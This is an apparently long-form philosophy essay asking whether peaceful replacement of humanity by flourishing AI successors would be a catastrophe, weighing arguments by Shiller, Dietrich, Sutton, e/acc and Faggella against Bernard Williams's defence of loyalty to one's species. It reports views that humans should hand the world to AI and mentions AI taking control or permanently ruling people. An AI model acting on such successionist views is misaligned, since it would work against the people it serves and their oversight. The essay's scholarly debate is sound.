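# Partiality toward humanity as a reason to call replacement by flourishing AI successors a catastrophe

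## The question and how to set up the comparison

AI successionism is the belief that artificial minds are humanity's rightful heirs and that people should hand the world over to them, even if humans go extinct as a result. Most people would probably find this idea repugnant, partly because a machine takeover sounds like a massacre. But suppose humanity ends without violence and AI minds with good lives carry on. An observer who gives equal weight to everyone's interests may then see little loss. Many people would still see a catastrophe, and the reason that comes most naturally to them is that humanity is theirs. Whether that kind of reason can support so strong a verdict is a question in moral philosophy, and some of the people who build AI have already taken a side on it.

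The best-known exchange on this subject is a private quarrel between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had helped to found, and told the jury about a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk raised the risks, Page, by Musk's account, called him a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist"), someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Critics use the term speciesism, by analogy with racism, for weighing interests by species membership. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists". The date of the quarrel is uncertain, since Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, placed it at a birthday party in 2013.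 Page's general position is clearer. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* cites by way of a Wall Street Journal essay, Page argued passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain it.

By 2026 the two men's positions were no longer so clearly opposed. In 2014 Musk had publicly hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system), according to Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man* in Arena Magazine. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for such a bootloader, and in December he said that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*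 (2026). Successionism also has its own symposium, which staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended in September 2025, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

### Four worlds

Page and Musk could both have said that they opposed human extinction. Émile Torres thinks this statement has no meaning until the speaker explains what "human extinction" covers. Some writers count any worthy successor as human, so two people can agree on avoiding extinction while one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other would be glad to see it replaced (Torres 2025, *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*). In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the species dies out for good, like the dodo, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. In a comment at Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers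 Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres said that most of their own survey of philosophers assumes terminal extinction, which a respondent could picture with or without successors.

Successors are AI minds that are conscious, live good lives and continue after humans are gone. If we include them, there are four worlds to compare.

| World | Human beings | AI minds with good lives | In Torres's terms |
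|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | Yes | No | No extinction |
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No extinction |
| Replacement | No | Yes | Terminal extinction, but not final |
| Empty world | No | No | Terminal and final extinction |

The empty world is a little barer than final extinction strictly requires, because animals could outlive humanity. It contains no minds at all.

Replacement is easily confused with two other ideas. The first is disempowerment. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently, and who thinks this much better than everyone dying. That future may be miserable, but human beings still exist in it, so it belongs under coexistence. The second is transformation, where people merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*,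 objects that the new label "successionism" obscures the enthusiasts who want this, since they reject successionism but still expect transformed versions of themselves to supplant the biological species. Whether an uploaded person or an AI could count as human is a separate question. In the table, "human beings" means members of *Homo sapiens*.

Calling replacement a catastrophe implies that it is far worse than some alternative, but people seldom say what the alternative is. One possibility is a future with humans alone. The successors' lives may be as good as the human lives they replace, and there may be many more of them, so anyone who thinks replacement is far worse than that future has to show that the presence of human beings matters enormously in itself.

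Coexistence is an easier comparison. Like replacement, it includes successors with good lives, but it also includes humans, so on most views it is better unless the humans use resources that would have supported more successors. It is harder to show that the gap is wide. An observer who counts everyone equally could accept the ranking but call the difference trivial if there are trillions of successors and only billions of humans. The ranking also doesn't settle whether replacement is worse than a future with humans alone, since someone could consistently rank coexistence first, replacement second and humans alone third.

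The strongest version of the claim is that replacement is nearly as bad as an empty world. This could be because the successors' good lives count for almost nothing, or because humanity's survival counts for so much that those lives make little difference by comparison. Loyalty to humanity doesn't support the first reason. A mother who loves her son more than all other children has no reason to think that other children's pain is unreal. Loyalty could at most support giving enormous weight to human survival.

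A catastrophe here means an outcome far worse than the human future it displaces, so replacement should usually be compared with a future of humans alone, or with coexistence where that was a real possibility. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Torres retells, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Parfit asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all future people from existing, along with everything of value in their lives. If flourishing successors follow the war that kills everyone, the deaths are as terrible as before, but much of the value that Parfit feared losing can still come about. Someone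 who still sees an enormous gap between the two wars then needs another reason for it.

### Impartiality, partiality and two kinds of value

An impartial view gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A triage nurse acts on such a view during her shift when she treats the sickest patient first, whether or not she knows him. Those who welcome replacement rely heavily on impartial reasoning, though its implications for flourishing successors take longer to explain.

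Partiality means giving some beings or things extra weight because of one's relation to them. For example, a man who spends his Saturday helping a friend move house does not have to prove that no stranger needed him more. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty to the human species.

Agent-relative value is value that depends on who is judging or acting. A child's welfare has special weight for its parents, who may spend money on its schooling that they would not spend on the neighbours' children. The neighbours have the same kind of reason to favour their own. Neither couple is mistaken, and neither has to claim that its child matters more from a neutral standpoint.

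Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, regardless of how useful it is. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, takes this definition from the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that humanity has final value. A family that values a grandfather's pocket watch this way keeps it even though any phone tells the time better, and would refuse to swap it for a more accurate watch.

The watch also illustrates the difference between final value and partiality. If it is rare, a museum with no connection to the grandfather has reason to preserve it; if it is ordinary, perhaps only the family does. Similarly, if humanity has final value that anyone ought to recognise, a visitor from another star would have reason to regret its end, without any appeal to loyalty. If humanity instead matters specially to human beings, the visitor could be indifferent without making a mistake. The reply to the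 successionists that Vox printed, "we're valuable to us", is of this second, agent-relative kind. It may be true, and it may be enough for a human reader. But successors could say the same about themselves, so the reply cannot show that replacement is worse for the universe at large.

Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, distinguishes the welfare of future lives from the additional values, including final value, that several theorists attach to the existence of humanity itself. Most thinking about extinction has not needed this distinction. An empty world would have neither welfare nor humanity, so someone who dreads it need not know which she cares about. The distinction matters for replacement by flourishing AI successors, which would leave a world with abundant welfare but no humans.

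### What the comparison takes for granted

The first stipulation is that the successors are conscious. If they were not, replacement would leave a world of running machines with no conscious beings, and an impartial observer would be as appalled as anyone. We have no such assurance about real AI systems. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports one view that pleasant or painful experiences are unlikely in artificial neural networks but very likely in emulations of whole brains.

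The successors must also live good lives, because a galaxy full of suffering minds would be a disaster by any impartial standard, and we wouldn't need loyalty to humanity to explain why. The experts' views leave room for doubt here too, since one of the answers listed under "optimism" in the same survey is only that the welfare of digital minds is "slightly positive in expectation".

In this comparison, nobody kills or coerces anyone to make room for the AI successors. In the simplest version, people freely have fewer children over several generations until there are none, and everyone alive lives out a full life. This is unlikely to happen. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, objects that those who hope for an AI-run world have not thought hard about how the transition would go when almost nobody on Earth wants it. This is a good objection to any actual plan for replacement,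 but it concerns consent, and it would apply equally to a plan by some humans to supplant all the others.

For the comparison to be fair, the humans must flourish as the successors do, a condition that discussions often leave out. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population, and elsewhere a world in which every human being leads a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, but few people would feel much loyalty to either as a future for humanity, and flourishing successors would too easily seem better.

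### Borrowed badness

These conditions guard against a very common mistake in arguments about replacement, which is to attribute the badness of killing, of suffering or of minds that feel nothing to partiality. A 2025 article by Torres on extinction caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, helps show how the mistake arises. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Equivalence views place all the badness in the process, in the suffering and the lives cut short. Further-loss views also count what the world lacks afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science. Pro-extinctionists hold that the condition afterwards would be better than continued human existence. Torres concludes that nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, would agree that murdering everyone on Earth would be extremely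 bad, and that opinions diverge sharply beyond that.

Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, finds the conclusion unoriginal and the literature review thin, and asks why these three positions should be the main ones. (Vilaça co-wrote a paper that Torres had linked to "digital eugenics", so the reply is partly self-defence.) The conclusion is indeed unsurprising, but it reflects agreement about killing, which disappears if no one is killed. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, thinks extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. Further-loss theorists may disagree, but Torres examines their views only for a superintelligence without moral worth of its own, not for flourishing successors.

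It is easy to reintroduce killing into the comparison. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) offered a "rough translation" of Musk's bootloader remark in which humanity builds an AI that "tramples us all" on its way to colonising the universe. Musk's remark doesn't mention trampling. A reader who is horrified by the translation may be reacting to the trampling, so she can't yet infer from her reaction how much the human species matters to her. The same goes for someone who says that the lights would go out when the last human died, because that person is imagining a world of successors without consciousness.

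Two cases help separate objections to killing from objections to replacement. In the first, someone kills every living person and then raises a new human population from frozen embryos. The species survives, but the act is still about as wrong as an act can be, so the loss of the species can't be what makes it wrong. In the second, everyone lives a full life, the last people die in old age, childless by choice, and conscious machines go on living well. Partiality, or the final value of humanity, has to justify only the dismay that remains in this second case. Some people will still feel most of their dismay, while others will find that they had mainly been objecting to murder.

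One harm is harder to exclude by stipulation. The last human generations might find their lives emptier if they knew that no other people would follow them. Samuel Scheffler has developed this thought into an argument about how much the living depend on those who come after. An impartial observer would also count the last generations' distress, since it is suffering like any other.

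## What impartial reasoning says about flourishing successors

Suppose the last humans have died in old age and a population of conscious machines is living well. An observer who gives equal weight to equal interests can't discount the machines' interests because they aren't human. If a machine's friendships are as good for it as a human's are for her, they count the same. So if the successors' lives are as good and as numerous as the human lives that would otherwise have followed, the observer sees no loss of welfare, and if they are better, he sees a gain. That is enough to make replacement look tolerable, and some philosophers go further and argue that people ought to bring it about.

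### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes two assumptions about the successors. The first is that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant feature they like, including consciousness, happiness, love and philosophical insight. Shiller doesn't try to prove that machines can be conscious, but he suggests that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, creatures made from them would act as we do, and it would then be hard to deny that they have experiences. The second assumption is that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out human flaws, since they wouldn't need to copy the ones evolution gave us. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, so we get stiff joints and failing memories, want things we can't have, and are often cruel to each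 other.

Shiller's reason for preferring a future with better lives is what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make future lives much better whenever the sacrifice on our side is fairly small, even if our choice changes who will live them. The last condition addresses the non-identity problem. If a government burns all its coal, the people who suffer from the hotter climate two centuries later would mostly never have been born under a cleaner policy, because their ancestors would have met different partners or had children at different times. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Shiller agrees with most people that the policy is still wrong, and concludes that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations, whoever they turn out to be, would lose far more than we gain.

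But a ban on harming the future is weaker than a duty to benefit it, and most of us think the difference matters in daily life. For example, I mustn't steal your bicycle, but I don't have to buy you one. Shiller argues that the difference disappears when our choices determine who will exist. The coal policy makes no particular person worse off, so it can only be wrong because it leads to a lower level of well-being than another policy would have. The same objection applies to passing up a benefit, which also leaves well-being lower than it could have been. He adds that almost every large policy does some damage in the far future, so if benefits didn't count, we could hardly justify doing anything.

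The last step depends on scarcity, since land, energy and raw materials are limited and humans need a lot of them. If the same resources could support artificial creatures with much better lives, Shiller thinks we should let our species die out and give the resources to them. He compares this to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Shiller sees no moral reason why that child has to be biological.

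He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for us to do as a species. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and allows that people may have a right to go on having children. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines the population shrinking over several generations while the last humans enjoy the company of their artificial offspring.

Shiller considers three objections. Some people think that struggle and limitation give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give the successors whatever obstacles are good for them, and that it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. He thinks repairing bodies that nobody designed for easy repair will be harder than building new ones, and even a perfected human would need farmland. He finds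 the objection from diversity harder to answer. It holds that perhaps we should preserve humanity for the same reason we preserve gorillas and blue whales, because the world is richer with them in it. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary much more than humans do, but he also says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

This concession weakens Shiller's argument more than he admits, because humans and AIs would still coexist in a world with even a few small human communities. His reason for ending humanity was that humans use resources that could support better lives, but ten thousand people on an island would use almost none. His argument may support reducing the human population from billions to thousands, but it gives hardly any reason to eliminate the remaining few. The islanders' wish to have grandchildren could easily outweigh that reason.

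Shiller says sceptics may take his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. They could doubt that we can make or recognise conscious machines, deny that we owe much to future generations, or find something valuable in humans that a machine can't replace. He also mentions our attachment to our own species, but treats it as a bias comparable to favouring one's own race. Anyone who thinks this attachment is a good reason to oppose replacement has to show why the comparison fails.

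### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider a scenario in which runaway climate change or incurable viruses are making the Earth uninhabitable for humans, but slowly enough to leave time for preparation. They think extinction would be terrible, and they want to save what they can. In their view, humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They also draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the total value of the domain around it. If there are no minds anywhere else, human extinction could remove most of the value in the universe, unless someone or something carries that value on.

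Lavazza and Vilaça's candidate successors are humanoid robots, many of which would imitate particular people, as the robot Klara is supposed to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. These imitators would take in their originals' memories through stories, pictures and sounds. A machine-learning algorithm would choose the traits that all the robots should share, such as rationality and an aversion to harming others. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the robots would be conscious as we are, and they accept that unconscious successors would preserve only part of the value of the human world. But the robots might still behave well, and might even restart biological life from simple chemicals.

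In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, when the effort of creating successors could go into preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might hold off a hostile superintelligence. Erler replies that an AI capable of protecting the successors should be able to protect humans as well. Erler still thinks it may be wise to have successors as insurance against extinction, but doubts the value of a world of brilliant machines with no experiences. Erler compares it to being offered many extra years of life, but only as a sleepwalker, who would write a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. Erler thinks few people would want this, and that we would have much stronger reasons to create conscious successors. If the people who lived before could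 also survive as those successors, Erler would call the extinction "benign", because people would outlive their species.

We are assuming that the successors are conscious, so they pass Erler's test. But in this emergency the alternative to replacement is an empty world, so the proposal doesn't show that replacement is as good as a human future. Someone can strongly prefer replacement to an empty world and still consider it a catastrophe compared with human survival. *Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this position. It supports trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing a successor for being "better", and prefers a future of human descendants even if that future contained less total welfare.

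Lavazza and Vilaça value humans for being conscious and rational, but a conscious, rational machine has the same claim to be valued. Anyone who wants to rank a human future far above replacement by such machines therefore needs another reason to care about humans.

### Dietrich's argument from human wrongdoing

In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), the philosopher Eric Dietrich also wants machines to replace us, but mainly because of the harm we do to others. Humans are causing a mass extinction, and he cites a warning that half of all species could disappear within a century. We also lie to, rob, rape and murder one another. Dietrich thinks that evolution explains much of this behaviour, and that education therefore won't cure it. He thinks our art and science once justified our continued existence, but now that AI is a real possibility, he says we should build machines that have only our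 good qualities and then leave.

Dietrich takes seriously the objection that such machines would be dull, because they would inherit a finished scientific picture of the world and might never feel the wonder that leads people to make art or do science. He replies that they would still have philosophical problems, such as why consciousness is so hard to explain, and that these are strange enough to fill any thinking being with awe.

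Dietrich's and Shiller's arguments are independent. If humans became perfectly gentle but still grew old and ill, Dietrich would have little reason to object to them, but Shiller would still want to replace us. If the machines were harmless but no happier than we are, Shiller's argument would lose most of its force, while Dietrich's would be unaffected. They also disagree about animals. Dietrich wants humans to go so that other living things can be left in peace. Shiller suggests in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much.

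I doubt that Dietrich's argument works, even for someone with no loyalty to humanity. The evolutionary account of rape that he relies on is heavily disputed. More importantly, the amount of bad behaviour that an evolved tendency produces can vary. Homicide rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose people have the same evolutionary history. If we can reduce the wrongdoing, an impartial observer has reason to favour doing so, but no reason yet to favour getting rid of everyone, including the victims. The argument is also largely irrelevant to a fair comparison, in which the humans flourish as the successors do.

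### Acceptable, better or inevitable

People who welcome replacement often conflate three claims: that it is acceptable, that it is better than a human future, and that it is inevitable. An outcome can be acceptable without being better, as when someone doesn't mind moving to a house that is no nicer than their old one. And an outcome isn't acceptable just because it is inevitable. Doctors treat pneumonia, for example, even though all their patients will eventually die.

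An AI company researcher whom Vox met at the 2025 successionist symposium made the most modest claim, that replacement is acceptable. He said humans don't need to survive, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in some sense. "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it," he said. His view doesn't depend on the machines' lives being better than ours.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec went further, claiming that our genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" by giving rise to AIs that will replace us, and that we should welcome the flourishing of "the children of our minds" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). Erler lists Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who suggested that replacement could be desirable under certain conditions.

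Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through reward and trial and error), relies mostly on inevitability. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or shared view unites humanity and decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
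4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AIs, or to augmented humans, is inevitable. But even if all four steps of his argument are right, they don't imply that humans will disappear. Humans are smarter and more powerful than ants, and there are still many ants. The steps support the claim that humans will lose control, which is compatible with humans and their successors coexisting.

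Sutton predicts succession and encourages people to feel proud of it. He sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. Yet he told Patel that whether we treat AIs as our offspring or regard them with horror feels to him like a choice. He also acknowledged that succession could turn out badly and wanted any change to be voluntary. Truthdig quotes a stronger earlier remark, that "we should not resist" succession even though AIs might displace us from existence. Sutton doesn't argue in either statement that the successors' lives would be better than human lives. Patel accepted all four steps and still wasn't reassured. He pointed out that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if they were Nazis, even though they were our own kind.

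Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, and its supporters use physics to argue that what is inevitable is also good. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. Life and intelligence are good at this, so the two expect greater and smarter civilisations to win out. They want to follow this "will of the universe", and say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They also think intelligence must move to non-biological forms to spread to the stars, which they regard as an improvement. They don't say that humans should die out, but Vox's 2026 account describes the movement as willing to press ahead even at humanity's expense.

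We can't infer what to want from a tendency in physics. A reader's comment below the notes illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. He may be right about the chemistry, but she still has good reason to find another doctor.

Daniel Faggella, who organised the symposium, gives the clearest version of the claim that replacement is better. His podcast is about "how we should define and create a worthy successor", so he evidently doesn't think any powerful AI will do. In his symposium talk, according to Vox, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The astronomer Martin Rees takes a similar view in *If They're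 Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast. According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species.

Faggella's image is a good one, but it doesn't support replacement. You can light one torch from another without putting the first one out.

### Impartial reasons against replacement

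The torch example suggests that even a strictly impartial person may have good reason to oppose replacement. If there is room for both humans and AIs, she can prefer coexistence because it contains more good lives. In an essay about handing decisions over to AIs, the research organisation Forethought suggests that current human values could govern the region of space around us, while distant regions could be devoted to producing as much value as possible. The essay isn't about replacement, but the same division would let humans continue, and the successors would lose very little.

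An impartial person would also count the interests of people alive now. Many of them want children and grandchildren, and hope that their language or religion will continue. If a government ended human reproduction against their will, the harm would be enormous, and recognizing it wouldn't require loyalty to the species. How much this counts against replacement depends on how much weight one gives the welfare of beings who don't exist yet. Someone who adds up all present and future welfare may decide that the successors' long and happy future outweighs the disappointment of eight billion people.

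Others think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On that view, neither AI successors nor future humans lose anything if they never exist, so the wishes of living people can settle the matter. If everyone alive were content to be the last generation, someone who held this view would have no reason to think replacement bad, let alone catastrophic.

Uncertainty gives an impartial planner another reason to keep humans around. Lavazza and Vilaça would build successors as insurance against the loss of humanity. By the same logic, we should keep humanity as insurance against a mistake about the successors. If the last human died and the successors turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. This is a very strong reason not to choose replacement in practice, but it gives us no reason to think the outcome would be bad if the successors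 really are conscious and flourishing, as we are assuming.

A defender of partiality shouldn't count any of these reasons as support for her view. If a harmless but incurable condition left the last human generation childless, and flourishing machines then carried on, an impartial observer would regret the grief of the couples who wanted children. Anyone who thinks this outcome is far worse than an ordinary human future, after allowing for that grief, needs a reason that the impartial observer doesn't have.

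## Williams's defence of loyalty to one's species

Bernard Williams thought that human beings constantly give one another more weight than an impartial observer would, and that they may reasonably do so. He defended this view in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published in 2006, three years after his death. His main opponent is Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) inspired campaigns against factory farming and animal experiments. Williams doesn't discuss AI, but he ends with stories about intelligent visitors from space that raise many of the questions conscious machines would.

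### Mattering to us

Williams starts with the old belief that humans matter to the universe. Some Renaissance writers thought we were the most perfect creatures in it. Luther thought we were wretched and fallen, but that our fall was of the greatest concern to God. Williams finds a trace of the same belief in Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about how small and short-lived we are in a vast universe. Someone who says that humanity has almost no cosmic importance is still measuring it on a cosmic scale, and Williams thinks there is no such scale. He prefers the attitude of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

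If there is no cosmic point of view, human life can't be judged unimportant from it, but it can still matter from ours. For example, when people campaign for human rights, they mean rights that everyone has because they are human. Critics sometimes take this as a claim that humans are more important than other creatures in absolute terms. Williams says it need only mean that humans are more important to us, which is unsurprising. In the terms introduced earlier, he is talking about agent-relative value.

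Williams's view undercuts some of the enthusiasm for replacement. If he is right, the AI researcher who told Vox that he was okay with human extinction "on the cosmic level" was appealing to a level that doesn't exist, and the "will of the universe" that effective accelerationists want to follow doesn't exist either. But anyone who calls replacement a catastrophe can't appeal to the universe either, and has to explain why it is enough that replacement would be a catastrophe for us.

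More careful opponents can make their case without appealing to a literal cosmic point of view. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books about Singer's debates with his critics, Singer uses "the point of view of the universe", a phrase from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, as a metaphor for the human ability to care equally about the welfare of every being that can feel. Williams assumes that Singer would want to defend a more modest view of this kind, and replies to it separately.

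### Why rationality needs a reason too

Singer thinks "it's a human being" isn't a reason for anything, and that without further justification a preference for humans is a prejudice like racism. Williams asks what Singer would appeal to instead. Singer's answer is a form of personism, the view that moral claims rest on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, not on species. A personist judging how wrong it would be to kill a creature has to check which of these capacities that particular creature has. Williams thinks we don't normally reason like this. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how rational they are.

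He then asks why self-awareness and rationality should count. One answer is that we value them, since our whole way of life depends on them. Williams accepts this, but points out that we also value human beings, so the answer supports "it's a human being" as a reason just as well. Another answer is that it is simply better for the world to contain rational creatures. Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic scale, along with the pleasant idea that our own best features are "being cheered on by the universe". Similarly, he says that the variety of insects is as amazing as anything evolution has produced, but a farmer who sprays his wheat with insecticide doesn't have to believe that the world is better with more people and fewer beetles.

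So if "we care about it" is a good enough reason for the personist to give weight to rationality, it is a good enough reason for someone loyal to humanity to give weight to humanity. This answers the charge that loyalty to humanity is groundless in a way that personism isn't, but it doesn't refute personism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams against his critics but concedes that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality without caring about humanity as such.

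Julian Savulescu, whose principle about choosing children Shiller borrowed, doesn't accept that the two are in the same position. In a 2010 essay that Grau quotes, he says that we have a reason to value the capacities of persons whether or not we care about them. Similarly, the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve a stranger's pain even if the stranger means nothing to us. Williams denied that there are such reasons. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if she could arrive at it by sound reasoning from motives she already has. Savulescu finds this absurd, because parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them.

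Grau replies that Savulescu oversimplifies Williams's view. Williams counts loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as motives, along with desires, and people can change these motives through reflection and imagination. A father who feels nothing for his daughter may still see, starting from other things he cares about, that he ought to look after her. Grau also points out that even if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Savulescu gives no argument that such reasons favour rationality and leave humanity out. Instead he argues that we already care about persons rather than humans, and his evidence is that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never wake up. Grau answers with the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or feelings, but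 we still treat it as the body of a human being.

Grau makes a good point that there could be an independent reason to care about humanity, although he doesn't show that there is one. His defence of Williams's own theory of reasons is less helpful to opponents of replacement. If reasons depend on our motives, a successionist who has thought hard about humanity and still feels no tie to it may have no reason to be loyal. Others can't then say he has overlooked anything, even if they dislike his attitude. Singer has a similar difficulty on the other side. According to The New York Review of Books, he is often drawn to the view that reasons depend on desires, and he accepts that reason doesn't require people to give most of their money to those in great need. If reasons do depend on desires, he can't call loyalty to humanity irrational, even if he can call it immoral.

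Savulescu later returned to the example of the burning building in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016). He and his co-authors doubt that we would send all the help we could if the humans inside were permanently unconscious. They then imagine a permanently unconscious human in one room and a kindly extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person in another, and they think we would have to save the extraterrestrial. They find it plausible that we may save the human first only when the human is also a person. They conclude that partiality towards humanity gives us weak reasons at most, and that these may count only once we have done what we owe to persons of every kind.

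Flourishing successors would be persons, so on this view loyalty to humanity could do little more than break a tie. But the cases don't quite support that conclusion. They show that being human counts for little when consciousness has gone for good. A mother may have only weak reasons to keep her son's body alive once he can never wake up, but it doesn't follow that her reasons were weak when he was well. Only the last example, with a person in each room, bears on replacement. It shows that we may choose the human, but not how many extraterrestrials there would have to be before that choice became wrong.

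### The observer who felt everything

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by describing an ideal observer. In a well-known version from 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth called this observer "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version that Williams discusses, the observer knows about all the suffering in the world and wants there to be as little of it as possible. We, by contrast, feel more for a neighbour with a broken leg than for a thousand people in a distant earthquake, and more for people than for pigs. The observer is supposed to show us how we would feel and act without these biases.

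Williams first questions how the observer's feelings are supposed to guide our actions. Animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, and the observer would be aware of every mouse in an owl's claws, which raises the question of whether we should police nature. Utilitarians tend to say that we have better uses for our time. Williams suspects that they are looking for a respectable way to say what most of us think, that the idea is crazy.

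His second doubt is more serious. He asks us to imagine sharing the observer's awareness for a few seconds, so that the pain of every creature alive was as vivid to us as our own. It would be unbearable, and if we then acted on what we had felt, he says, we would annihilate the planet if we could, along with any other planet with as much suffering on it. Williams concludes that the observer is no guide to how we should live. He calls our inability to care equally about all suffering "a condition of our existence and our sanity", not a prejudice. He thinks people can extend their sympathy a long way, including to animals, but that they do so as human beings, and he notes that English has long used the word "humane" for such sympathy.

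Singer and Savulescu both reply that this argument is aimed at the wrong theory. An observer who cares only about suffering fits negative utilitarianism, the view that we should reduce suffering but needn't increase happiness. In the 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer says he has never held that view. He wants the best results on balance for everyone affected, and he counts their pleasures as well as their pains. He thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who counted both to want the planet destroyed.

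Williams said that he was taking the simplest version of the observer, but Grau thinks the argument works against every version. According to Grau, a being anything like us who really felt all the world's pain would be in such torment that feeling the world's pleasures as well would hardly console it. He compares a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world where people were finally happy if this required having one small child tortured to death. Alyosha says he wouldn't. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists. Savulescu also objects that it must be possible to care equally about all suffering, since Singer tries to do so and is still alive. Grau answers that Singer accepts a duty to care equally, which is nothing like feeling everyone's pain.

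We can judge impartially without being in the observer's condition, though Grau may well be right about what that condition would be like. A triage nurse doesn't feel each patient's pain as if it were hers, and she couldn't do her job if she did. Someone who wants to compare a human future with a future of AI successors only has to ask how good the lives in each would be, and ordinary sympathy is enough for that. Williams shows that we can't feel equally for everyone, but the impartial case for replacement only requires us to count everyone equally when we compare outcomes, and he doesn't show that we can't do that.

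The argument could even help the successionists. If designers could build successors without the flaws that make humans unhappy, as Shiller expects, an observer who felt every pain might want to end the human world but leave the successors' world alone. This could give a reader who trusts the observer another reason to welcome replacement, although Williams would take it as further grounds for ignoring the observer.

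### Visitors who can answer back

Williams says that the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them, because no other species on Earth can "answer back" with arguments and principles of its own. To see what would change if one could, he imagines intelligent aliens arriving with advanced technology and a society that runs on rules its members understand.

Williams looks for hard cases, because some encounters with aliens are easy to judge. If the aliens want to kill us, as in the film *Independence Day*, we defend ourselves, and it would be mad to stop and debate their rights. The case is just as easy if they have come to help us in ways that we recognise as help.

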